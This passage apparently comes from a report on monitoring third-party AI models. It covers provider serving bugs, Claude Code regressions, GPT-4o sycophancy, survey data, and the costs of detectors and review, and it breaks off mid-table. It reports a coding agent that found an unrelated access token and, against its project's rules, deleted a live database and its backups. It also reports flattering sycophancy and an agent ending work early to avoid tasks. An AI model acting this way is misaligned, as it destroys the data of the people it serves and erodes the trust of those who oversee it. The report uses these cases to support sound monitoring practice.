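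The compiler fault arose in the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Claude computed token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for the TPUs converted some of the calculations to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the system could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August), it deployed code that fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug. The system used a faster, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for certain batch sizes this method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

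Suppose the insurer's assistant has written that a policy pays up to "$", and the model gives "40" a probability of 97% as the next token. If "40" disappears from the list of candidates, the sampling logic chooses another, and the customer may read that the limit is $30 or $50. The sentence is still fluent and contains no odd characters. A rule that compares sums of money with the retrieved passages would catch many such errors, but it would miss a wrong word in a sentence without numbers.

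Even Anthropic's engineers struggled to reproduce the compiler fault, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on. They saw the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled the code back on 4 September. After user complaints suggested that Opus 3 was also affected, they rolled the code back there on 12 September. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but removed the code there as a precaution. Replaying a saved prompt once would have given a deployer even weaker evidence than usual.

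### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and tried changes on a small group of users. It gives several reasons why these didn't reveal the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final result may record a success. The evaluations were also noisy and were not run continuously on the servers customers were using. A test on a correctly configured server can't reveal that the router is sending some customers to a different one.

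The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change. Privacy controls restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported. A deployer has an advantage because it can keep its own conversations and, within its own privacy rules, search them for a pattern.

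Customers waited until 9 September, 35 days after the misrouting began, for the first detailed notice in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on the company's status page. In that notice, Anthropic credits detailed reports from users with helping to isolate the faults. The company also describes the misrouting as resolved, although the fix didn't reach all of Amazon's customers for another nine days.

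Notices posted during an incident can come sooner but contain less. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected parts of the company's API eight minutes after the investigation notice appeared. It did not give the cause or the share of traffic affected, or indicate whether the model was slow or its answers were wrong. A deployer could use the notice's timing to interpret its own alarms, but could not tell from the notice whether customers had received bad answers.

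### Claude Code and changes outside the model

In March and April 2026, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. Firms that sent their own requests to the same models through the API were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium because long periods of reasoning made the program appear frozen. It explained the change in a dialog box, and most users kept the new default. Many then found the results worse, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

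On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests didn't catch the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

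On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Users noticed the decline first, and Anthropic began investigating in early March. LeadDev reported that the postmortem appeared about seven weeks after the first change. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. A provider's initial reply is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong, since its staff may have checked only the API or may be using a different build of the product.

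A firm that uses a model through an API writes its own system prompt, sets the effort level and decides which parts of a conversation to send back, so it can record every change to these choices. A firm that buys a finished product leaves them to the vendor, who can change them even if the model name is pinned. That firm has to run its probe set through the product. In March 2026, probes sent to the API would have shown no decline, but comparing their steady scores with falling product scores would have suggested that the problem was in the product.

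The probes also have to resemble the way employees use the product. A set of short, fresh prompts would never have triggered the deletion bug, but a probe that resumed a session after an hour might have. Firms could also have checked some signals that were simpler than answer quality. Each deletion prevented the system from reusing a stored copy of the earlier conversation, which takes less computation than processing it again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. A firm that tracked token use per session could have investigated that increase. Firms could probably have detected the limit on answer length by counting words.

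The risk is greater when no employee watches the work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* quotes a user who pointed out that people notice a decline during a conversation, but may not notice it in an automated pipeline until several tasks later. Other users complained that Claude Code passed tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected. They could see this only in detailed logs.

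### What one customer's logs could show

One group of engineers had kept logs detailed enough to look for the decline themselves. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files from 30 January to 1 April. TechRadar reported that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, made the same complaint on GitHub, based on an analysis of the same size.

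The analysis counted what the agent did, so it needed no ground truth. Until 12 February, the agent read 6.6 files for every file it edited, but from 8 to 23 March it read 2.0. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The engineers also wrote a script that stopped the agent from ending its work early when its message contained certain phrases, such as a suggestion to continue in a new session. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before then.

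The script's count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the engineers added each phrase after seeing the agent use it to avoid work, which fitted the script to the bad period. They had also moved from a few parallel sessions to ten or more, on more projects. Claude itself wrote the analysis, and most of the January logs were missing. Still, a drop in reads per edit is a sensible reason to investigate, and any firm that stores its agents' traces can calculate it.

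The logs did not establish a cause. InfoQ found that the symptoms closely matched the three changes Anthropic later described. The timing fits less well, because the agent was already down to 2.8 reads per edit in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of those changes. The growing workload or an earlier change may explain that early drop.

In another case, the cause became clearer only with the provider's data. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team examined five transcripts from a user who had complained. Anthropic's telemetry confirmed that the user's sessions had requested high effort on every turn. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The user could see the invented facts but couldn't confirm without Anthropic's data that reasoning was missing. The log analysis had included a request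 that Anthropic report the number of reasoning tokens with each response, as OpenAI does. With that number, a deployer could flag every answer written without reasoning for an extra check.

### An update that users liked

A deployer that relied on customer ratings would have misread the failure of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model in ChatGPT more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a training signal. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the new signals weakened an existing one that had limited sycophancy.

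OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial of the new version with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though some may not have used this model. The update reached everyone on GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which probably helps explain why OpenAI recognised the problem in three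 days. OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether firms that used GPT-4o through the API had the same problem.

A firm whose employees used ChatGPT could have detected the change with probes that contain a false claim. For example, an insurer could insist in a prompt that a policy pays for a rental when the attached text excludes it, and count how often the model corrects the claim. If the share of corrections fell from 95% to 80%, about 73 answers from before the change and 73 from after would be enough to detect the drop. These percentages are illustrative, because OpenAI didn't publish the size of the change. The firm would also have had to anticipate sycophancy, which OpenAI had not done in its release process.

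### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. PocketOS used the agent through Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and hosted the database with the cloud company Railway. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the incident from the customer's side. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Abdelwahab, confirms the main steps.

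The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send Railway a deletion command. The volume held the live data. Railway's API deleted the volume and its backups without requiring confirmation. The whole process took nine seconds.

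Crane alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane helped the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database from its own systems.

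Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data. He wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but acknowledged that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Crane also published the agent's "confession", which listed the rules it had broken. The confession shows that the agent could repeat the rules, but it is weak evidence of why the agent broke them.

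To save the data, a monitor would have had to inspect the agent's shell commands and hold this one for approval, because an alarm after the command was sent would have been too late. Crane points out that Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands and that his project's instructions also prohibited them. The refund rule in the previous section works because every payment goes through one tool that the shop controls. PocketOS's agent bypassed such a control by finding a token and calling the host directly. PocketOS could have prevented the loss more reliably by keeping live credentials out of the agent's reach and storing recent backups with another company.

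Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, and after the incident the company extended this delay to the API so that these deletions could be reversed. Before the incident, a Railway employee had explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. The thread was about a volume deleted on 13 April, and the visible part doesn't establish whether a person or an agent had deleted it.

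### Failures that never reach a report

The PocketOS case became well known because the company's founder wrote a detailed post that spread widely. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, wrote that an agent asked to analyse a connection error had deleted a database and its disk. That thread received no replies. Incident databases can't include such failures unless somebody reports them.

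Entries based on early reports can also be wrong about the outcome. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. According to Crane's post, the 30 hours was how long he had waited for an answer about recovery, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup. Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway had recovered the data.

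In the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, nearly all the evidence about causes and affected traffic comes from the providers. Their admissions that their own tests failed are embarrassing, which makes them fairly credible. Outsiders can't check other statements, such as Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand. The providers also chose which incidents to explain in detail.

In the Anthropic cases, users complained before the company had found the cause. Public postmortems are a poor guide to how often providers' monitors work, though, because a fault that a monitor catches in five minutes seldom leads to one. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a less selective record, Microsoft's internal incident database from June 2020 to February 2024. Monitors detected 61.7% of incidents in generative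 AI services, and engineers or customers reported the other 38.3%. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised in the AI services, compared with 3.8% elsewhere. These percentages are shares of alarms, so they can't be compared with a detector's false-alarm rate, which is a share of sound outputs. Part of the gap may be because the AI services were new, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents, the service returned a response and no error, but the content was poor or a filter had malfunctioned. Users often discovered these failures. The data come from one company and end in early 2024, and monitors may have improved since then.

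These records include only failures that someone noticed. Anthropic opened its 2025 investigation only as complaints became more frequent and persistent. If a traffic change hadn't raised the share of misrouted requests from 0.8% to as much as 16%, the routing error might have continued much longer, or ended unnoticed with a later update. Average detection times from published cases are therefore probably too short.

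Times in the table run from the start of each fault. The last column is a judgement based on how each fault behaved, because none of these reports describes a deployer's monitor that both caught the fault and identified its cause.

| Failure and cause | Traffic affected | Who noticed first | Detected after | Repaired after | Could a deployer's own monitor have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
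| Misrouting: routing error | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | Users | About three weeks | 30 days; 44 on Amazon's cloud | Not at 0.8%; near the peak, with about 5,900 scored prompts a side |
| Corrupted output: misconfigured servers | Not published | Not stated | At most 8 days | 8 days | Yes, with a character check |
| Missing tokens: compiler fault | Not published | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5, users for Opus 3 | At most 10 days for Haiku 3.5 | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 | Partly, by checking figures against documents |
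| Claude Code: lower default effort | Users who kept the default | Users | Within days | 34 days | Yes, by reading the notice and fixing the setting |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | Sessions resumed after an hour | Users | More than a week | 15 days | Perhaps, from token use or resumed sessions |
| Claude Code: limit on answer length | Not published | Users | At most 4 days | 4 days | The shorter answers, yes; the 3% drop, only with a large probe set |
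| GPT-4o sycophancy: training changes | All GPT-4o use in ChatGPT | Users and OpenAI | 3 days | About 5 days | Yes, with probes containing false claims |
| PocketOS deletion: agent with an overly powerful token | One company's database | The founder | Within 10 minutes | More than 30 hours | Only by blocking the command before it ran |

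## What surveys and workshops say firms do

Few deployers publish postmortems, so researchers usually have to ask firms how they monitor third-party models. Firms' responses suggest that most record what their AI systems do, but far fewer check whether the systems' answers and actions in live use are correct.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST held three workshops on monitoring in April and May 2025, with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. The resulting report, NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al., March 2026), groups the attendees' remarks and excerpts from 87 papers by theme into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table apply these categories to an insurer's assistant.

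| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of right answers about rental cover |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Waiting times and failed requests |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and whether it is clear to them | How often callers give up and ask for a person |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Attempts to get another customer's data |
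| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Whether the insurer keeps its logs long enough |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether one group of customers gets worse answers |

Many attendees couldn't see enough of the systems they were supposed to monitor. One had no way to know what third-party applications would do with the organisation's data. Others didn't know which AI services their staff used, since an insurance adjuster, for example, can ask a chatbot a question on her own phone and leave no record with the insurer.

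Attendees also lacked good ground truth, and some asked whether anyone had set a performance baseline. Without one, an insurer can't tell whether 87% accuracy is a decline. Systems that run across many servers scatter their logs, so one call about a rental car might leave records in the phone system, the retrieval software and the claims database.

Several attendees mentioned cost, which rises for long agent tasks and when a person has to review the output. They also had no trusted standards to follow. Some didn't know what to measure, which tools anyone had vetted, or what to do after a monitor raised an alarm.

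Rao and colleagues collected opinions but didn't test any monitoring method or count how many firms have each problem. Of the 157 people at the largest workshop, about 42 described themselves as deployers or distribution platforms and about 84 as academic researchers, though people could choose several roles. NIST didn't record the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The literature review stopped in June 2025, before researchers had published many of the methods described in earlier sections. One of these is B3IT, which a firm can try if it wants to detect a changed model and its endpoint allows the method.

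### How teams check agents in use

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents that already had users. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in production or in a pilot. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models, so most of them probably had to monitor a model they couldn't inspect.

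The study's best-known figure, that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation, comes from a question that only 31 people answered, in an optional second part of the survey. They ticked every method that gave them confidence in the quality of their system's output, so the answers don't show which method a team mainly relied on. About 23 ticked a human method, 16 a model-based method such as a judge model, and 13 a rule-based one. The human methods included red teaming, in which people try to provoke failures, often before release. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the 95% interval around 74% would run from 57% to 86%.

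In many of the systems described in the interviews, the agent proposes an action and an expert approves it. Every team that used a judge model also used human reviewers. At two of these teams, one of which automates insurance claims work, the judge gave each response a confidence score. Experts reviewed the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Pan and colleagues don't report how many errors the experts found in the random samples.

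Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known correct outputs). They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on live users. The insurance team learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

### Limits that make agents easier to check

Teams also limited their agents' autonomy. Of 60 deployed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% for at most four. Teams often allowed prototypes and research systems more steps. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams defined the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan its own work.

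Many teams also limited the agent's access. Six made it read-only, so an agent diagnosing an outage, for instance, would write a report and leave the repair to an engineer. Three ran the agent in a sandbox, a copy of the system where mistakes do no damage. Another team gave the agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found it could sometimes get around those limits.

These limits reduce the harm an agent can do and make monitoring easier. A reviewer can follow a four-step run, and in the tests described earlier, judge models usually located errors more reliably in short traces than in very long ones. But a limit on steps wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, which a single command deleted.

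Human checking also takes time. Two-thirds of the systems for which Pan and colleagues have latency figures could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams didn't need real-time answers. An insurer's phone assistant can't wait for an expert to review each reply while the caller is on the line. At 1,000 requests an hour and three minutes per review, the insurer would need 50 people reviewing at any moment.

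Pan and colleagues present their results as qualitative evidence rather than estimates of how common each practice is. They found respondents through an agent conference, a meetup, an online course and their own professional networks, and set out to study successful deployments. Results can vary greatly depending on who answers. For example, about 61% of surveyed teams with deployed agents used a ready-made software framework, compared with three of the 20 teams interviewed.

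### Knowing that quality fell but not why

A firm can collect good evidence of a decline and still not know what to fix. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom built products on models they reached through an API. The practitioners had evaluation results but often couldn't tell whether the prompt, the retrieval system or the model had caused a failure. The paper appeared in April 2026, but the interviews took place between February and May 2025, so they are no newer than Pan and colleagues' evidence.

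An insurer in this position that saw accuracy fall from 90% to 87% would not know whether to rewrite the system prompt or complain to the provider. It could replay its prompts with the correct passage added, as described earlier, but only if it had saved them.

Many of the 19 practitioners relied on "vibe checks", in which someone reads a few outputs and forms an impression. Van der Maden and colleagues defend these as a necessary response to unpredictable models. Their defence is reasonable where quality is a matter of taste, as in the personalised maths stories that one of the products generated for children. Vibe checks are much worse at catching rare errors. If 2% of an assistant's answers are wrong, someone who reads 20 of them has a 33% chance of seeing at least one error.

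Large companies have similar difficulties. Nahar and colleagues studied Microsoft through 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, according to a summary by Van der Maden and colleagues. Teams there spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. Many had no effective way, beyond basic health checks, to evaluate a model whose answers vary.

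### Recording behaviour and judging it

Vendors' surveys are larger and measure the gap between keeping records and evaluating them. The most quoted is LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, which has 1,340 responses from November and December 2025. Its often-cited finding is that 89% of organisations have observability (the means to see what a system is doing) but only 52% run evaluations.

The original wording is narrower. The 89% have "some form of observability", and only 62% can inspect an agent's individual steps and tool calls. The 52% run offline evaluations, which try the agent on a test set, usually before release. The relevant figure for monitoring is the share that run online evaluations, which assess the agent's work in live use.

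| Practice | All respondents | Respondents with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed tracing of steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation at all | 29.5% | 22.8% |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison, because more than 40% of all respondents had no agent in production to evaluate. Even in that column, the gap between observability and online evaluation is 49 points, wider than the 37-point gap between the two headline figures.

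Recording answers is easier than checking them because the same software can log requests for any business, while each firm has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Suppose the insurer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that his policy pays for a rental. The log contains the question, the retrieved passages, the answer, the response time and a status code for success, but nothing that marks the answer as wrong. If the assistant gives 1,000 answers an hour and 2% are wrong, an insurer that only records them stores 480 wrong answers a day without knowing which they are.

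Records are more useful if they include what happened afterwards. In focus groups with 37 practitioners at seven organisations, *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found that teams also capture information from outside the system, such as customer segments and outcome metrics. For an insurer, outcome data could include settled claims.

A survey by the news site VentureBeat found an even lower rate of live checking, with 23% of enterprises running real-time quality checks on their agents' answers (*Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered*). Another 51% monitor only system health, such as uptime and request traces. Machine Learning Times adds that 17% mainly use evaluation tools from their model provider and another 17% have no dedicated tool.

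VentureBeat's 23% and LangChain's 44.8% may both be accurate, because a firm that scores a sample of yesterday's conversations runs an online evaluation but not a real-time check. VentureBeat also limited its survey to companies with at least 100 employees, whereas 49% of LangChain's respondents worked at smaller ones.

### Who runs the surveys and who answers them

LangChain sells LangSmith, a product for tracing and evaluating agents, and advertises it at the end of the survey. LangChain's customers and followers were probably more likely to respond, which would inflate the reported share of firms with observability. About 63% of respondents worked in technology, so the results are weak evidence about insurers or hospitals. Reporting a large gap in evaluation also helps LangChain sell its product, though that doesn't make the finding false.

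Dynatrace, which sells observability software, reports that 57% use observability in the stage it calls operationalization, compared with LangChain's 94% for agents in production. The two companies asked different people about different stages of work, so both figures could be right. Monte Carlo (2026), also a vendor, surveyed 260 practitioners at organisations with at least 1,000 employees and concluded that firms deploy agents faster than they learn to operate them.

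Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) reports that 70% of regulated enterprises update the software and models behind their agents at least every three months, compared with 41% of unregulated ones. Each update can make an old quality baseline useless, and a firm that changes its own system so often will struggle to tell its own mistakes from the provider's.

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses telemetry, the data that monitoring software collects automatically, from more than a thousand Datadog customers. Telemetry is better evidence of what systems do than managers' self-reports. But all of these firms already pay for monitoring, and telemetry on delays and failed requests can't show whether an answer about rental cover was right.

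### Whether firms are loosening control

The surveys seem to disagree about how much freedom firms give their agents. Fortune (2025) reported on a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, conducted by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services and sponsored by Workato and Amazon Web Services. Of the respondents, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore work. These results fit the short step limits in Pan and colleagues' study.

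By June 2026, however, 66% of VentureBeat's respondents either allowed some deployment without human review or were working towards it. Half of that group already allowed it, but only for low-risk agents. The question seems to be about approving an agent's release rather than each of its actions, so a firm could release an agent automatically and still require a person to sign off on large refunds. The two surveys reached different people almost a year apart, so they can't establish a trend.

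### Whether the monitoring catches failures

In VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, half of the 157 respondents said their company had released an agent or AI feature that passed internal evaluations and then caused a failure for customers. One in four said this had happened more than once. The respondents chose to take part, and VentureBeat treats the results as directional. The results show that a feature can pass evaluations and still fail after release, but without the number of failures the evaluations stopped, nobody can calculate what share of failures they catch.

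Counts of reported failures can make a firm with good monitoring look worse than a firm with none. Suppose two insurers' AI models each give 100 seriously wrong answers in a month. The first insurer has a monitor that catches 60 of them, while the second has none and hears about ten from customers. In a survey, the first would report 60 failures and the second ten.

Pan and colleagues asked which methods made people confident in their system, but confidence is no better as a measure. A team can be confident in a detector that misses nearly everything, as some of the safety judges described earlier did.

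Microsoft's incident records, discussed in the previous section, come closer to measuring detection, but they cover a company that runs its own AI services. To measure how well a deployer's monitoring detects errors, someone would have to plant known errors in its traffic or review a random sample of outputs, then count how many errors the monitor had flagged. Pan and colleagues plan to follow their survey with direct audits of deployed systems, which could provide such evidence.

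## Building and paying for monitoring at scale

To check its model's work as well as record it, a firm needs detectors, people to read the alerts, and a quick way to stop the model. The cost depends mainly on traffic. Suppose a large insurer's software makes one million model calls a day, about 40 times as many as the assistant in earlier examples, and 0.5% of those calls go wrong.

### The parts of a monitoring layer

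Every call should pass through a gateway, a program between the insurer's applications and the provider's endpoint. It adds the account key, forwards the request, and copies the prompt and response into a log. If only the gateway holds the key, no team can use the insurer's account without leaving a record. The gateway is also a convenient place to run fast checks, switch models or cut off an agent.

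The log should be structured, with named fields in each record such as the model requested, the model returned, the version of the system prompt, the token counts and the result of each check. An engineer can then compare refusals before and after a prompt edit with one query. Token counts help engineers diagnose faults as well as track spending. AAIF's *Agent observability*, a guide for engineers, describes an agent that pulled so much text into its prompts that it hit a rate limit late in its run. Its developers found the cause only when someone counted the tokens.

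The table shows how the parts affect customers. The delays are rough design figures, not measurements.

| Part | Delay for the customer | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A few milliseconds | No calls get through |
| Structured log | None, if the gateway writes it in the background | Calls continue without a record |
| Fast checks, such as rules and small detectors | Up to about 0.2 seconds | Unchecked answers go out, or none do |
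| Slower checks, such as judge models | None, because they run after the answer | Wrong answers wait longer for discovery |
| Scheduled probes | None | Nobody notices a silent change |
| Alert queue | None | Reviewers see an empty screen, as on a good day |
| Human review | Minutes or hours for actions on hold | Alerts pile up until they are too old to help |
| Automatic responses | Usually the time of one more call | Bad answers go out, or a sound service stops |

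Half of these parts can fail without anyone noticing. To catch such failures, the insurer can feed a known wrong answer into the detectors every few minutes, without sending it to a customer, and page an engineer if no alert appears. It can also compare the number of calls at the gateway with the number of records in the log.

If a fast check crashes, the gateway can either let answers through unchecked or hold them back. Suppose the check is down for 0.1% of calls, or 1,000 a day. Letting those answers through would give customers about five wrong answers, while holding them back would leave 1,000 customers without a reply. The insurer should therefore let answers about rental cars through but hold payments back, because most payments can wait a few minutes.

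The insurer also has to run enough copies of each check. The average number of checks in progress is the number of calls per second multiplied by the seconds each check takes. One million calls a day is about 12 a second, and perhaps 35 at the busiest time. At that peak, a detector that takes 0.2 seconds would be checking about seven answers at once, and a judge model that takes three seconds would be checking about 105.

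### Retrying, switching models and stopping an agent

The simplest automatic response to a failed call is to try again. During an outage, three retries per request would quadruple the traffic to a service that is already overloaded, so the gateway should wait longer before each retry and soon give up. Retrying is riskier when the request triggers an action. If a shop's refund request times out, the refund may already have gone through, and a second request would pay the customer twice. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and making the payment system reject any number it has already processed.

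If the provider's service stays down, the gateway can send requests to another model. The insurer has to test its prompts on that model beforehand, because the same system prompt can produce different behaviour and the detectors may catch fewer of the new model's errors. The insurer can check whether the fallback still works by running the probe set on it and sending it 1% of live traffic. The fallback could still run short of capacity in a large outage, when other customers switch to it too.

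A fallback from the same provider doesn't help if the provider's whole service fails. If the assistant and its judge model share a provider, a partial outage may leave the assistant answering while the judge times out. A gateway that lets unchecked answers through would then release all of them. A complete outage doesn't create this risk, because there are no answers to check. The insurer can reduce the risk by keeping a small detector on its own machines. It should also keep its own copy of its logs and test cases, because it may lose any that are stored only in the provider's dashboard if it changes provider.

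Blocking an agent's model calls keeps it from choosing new steps, but any tool calls it has already made continue. To stop the agent fully, the shop must also revoke its credentials and cancel any queued refunds. Someone then has to finish the cases it left half done, such as those where a customer received a refund but no email. It helps to rehearse these steps on a test agent and time them.

Many firms would be slow to stop an agent. Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) reports that 36% could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes. Managers may overestimate their firms' ability to do so, since 62% of senior leaders reported having automated rollbacks or kill switches, compared with 52% of engineers and developers. A delay can cause harm. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and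 Nguyen, 2026) describes an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

### What one million calls a day cost to check

The insurer's one million calls include 5,000 failures. Suppose it checks every answer with a detector that has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, which is better than most detectors managed in the tests described earlier. The detector would flag 4,500 of the failures and 19,900 of the 995,000 sound answers, so 18% of its 24,400 alerts would be real.

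At three minutes each, reviewing the alerts takes 1,220 hours a day. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful work a day, the insurer needs about 203 people on duty every day, or 285 employees who each work five days a week. At $30 an hour, the work costs $36,600 a day. The model calls cost $10,000 at the one cent each assumed earlier.

A second detector can filter the alerts before people see them. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, that leaves 4,050 real failures and 995 false alarms, or 5,045 alerts in all. Review then takes 252 hours a day, costs about $7,570 and needs 42 people on duty. But overall recall falls from 90% to 81%, so 950 failures a day go undetected instead of 500.

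Judge models are cheap by comparison. The table uses the prices that Rao and Callison-Burch paid in their 2026 comparison of judges.

| Daily cost | Jev | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging all one million calls | $13 | $365 | $4,100 |
| Judging only the 24,400 alerts | $0.31 | $9 | $100 |

These costs assume that the insurer's texts are about as long as those in the comparison. If they were ten times longer, running Gemini on every call would cost about $41,000 a day, more than having people review all the alerts. Running it only on the alerts would cost $1,000 and still save about $29,000 in reviewers' time.

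Whether the second detector is worth using depends on how much a missed failure costs. Without it, the insurer catches another 450 failures a day and pays about $29,000 more for review, or $65 per extra failure. That is too much for catching a vague answer about opening hours but probably well worth paying to catch a wrongly refused claim, so the insurer could send alerts about refusals straight to people and use the second detector on the rest.

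The insurer could have the model rewrite all 24,400 flagged answers for about $244 a day, and reviewers could then read only the rewrites that the detector flags again. But a rewrite won't correct an error that the model makes every time.

A firm with only enough reviewers for a normal day will also have too few when failures rise. If an unannounced change doubles the failure rate to 1%, the two detectors together produce 9,090 alerts instead of 5,045, and review takes 455 hours instead of 252. That 80% rise in alerts is easy to notice. Alerts from the first detector alone would grow by only 18%, because most of them are false on any day.

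If reviewers can't keep up, they need to read the alerts with the highest expected losses first. A simple estimate of expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by the money at stake. A 10% chance of an error in a $2,000 payment gives an expected loss of $200, so that alert ranks above one with a 90% chance of an error in a $20 refund, where the expected loss is $18.

Computer security teams already work with queues of about this size. IBM's *Observability in the agentic era* cites a report by the security company Vectra that these teams receive an average of 4,500 alerts a day and respond to about a third of them. If the insurer's reviewers read a random third of their alerts, they would catch 27% of failures instead of 81%.

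### If both detectors make the same mistakes

The saving from the second detector depends on its rejecting false alarms that the first one raised. This is harder than rejecting ordinary sound answers, because an answer that confuses one detector may well confuse another. The earlier formula for two judges with correlation *ρ* extends to detectors that flag answers with different probabilities, *a* and *b*. The chance that both flag an answer is

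$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

For sound answers, *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.05, while both are 0.90 for failures. The table includes Hossain and colleagues' correlations for three leading models (0.56) and for leading models paired with small open-weight ones (0.07). These correlations come from a different task, so the results are only illustrative.

| Correlation | False alarms left | Real failures left | Hours of review a day | Overall recall |
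|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 995 | 4,050 | 252 | 81% |
| 0.07 | 3,120 | 4,082 | 360 | 82% |
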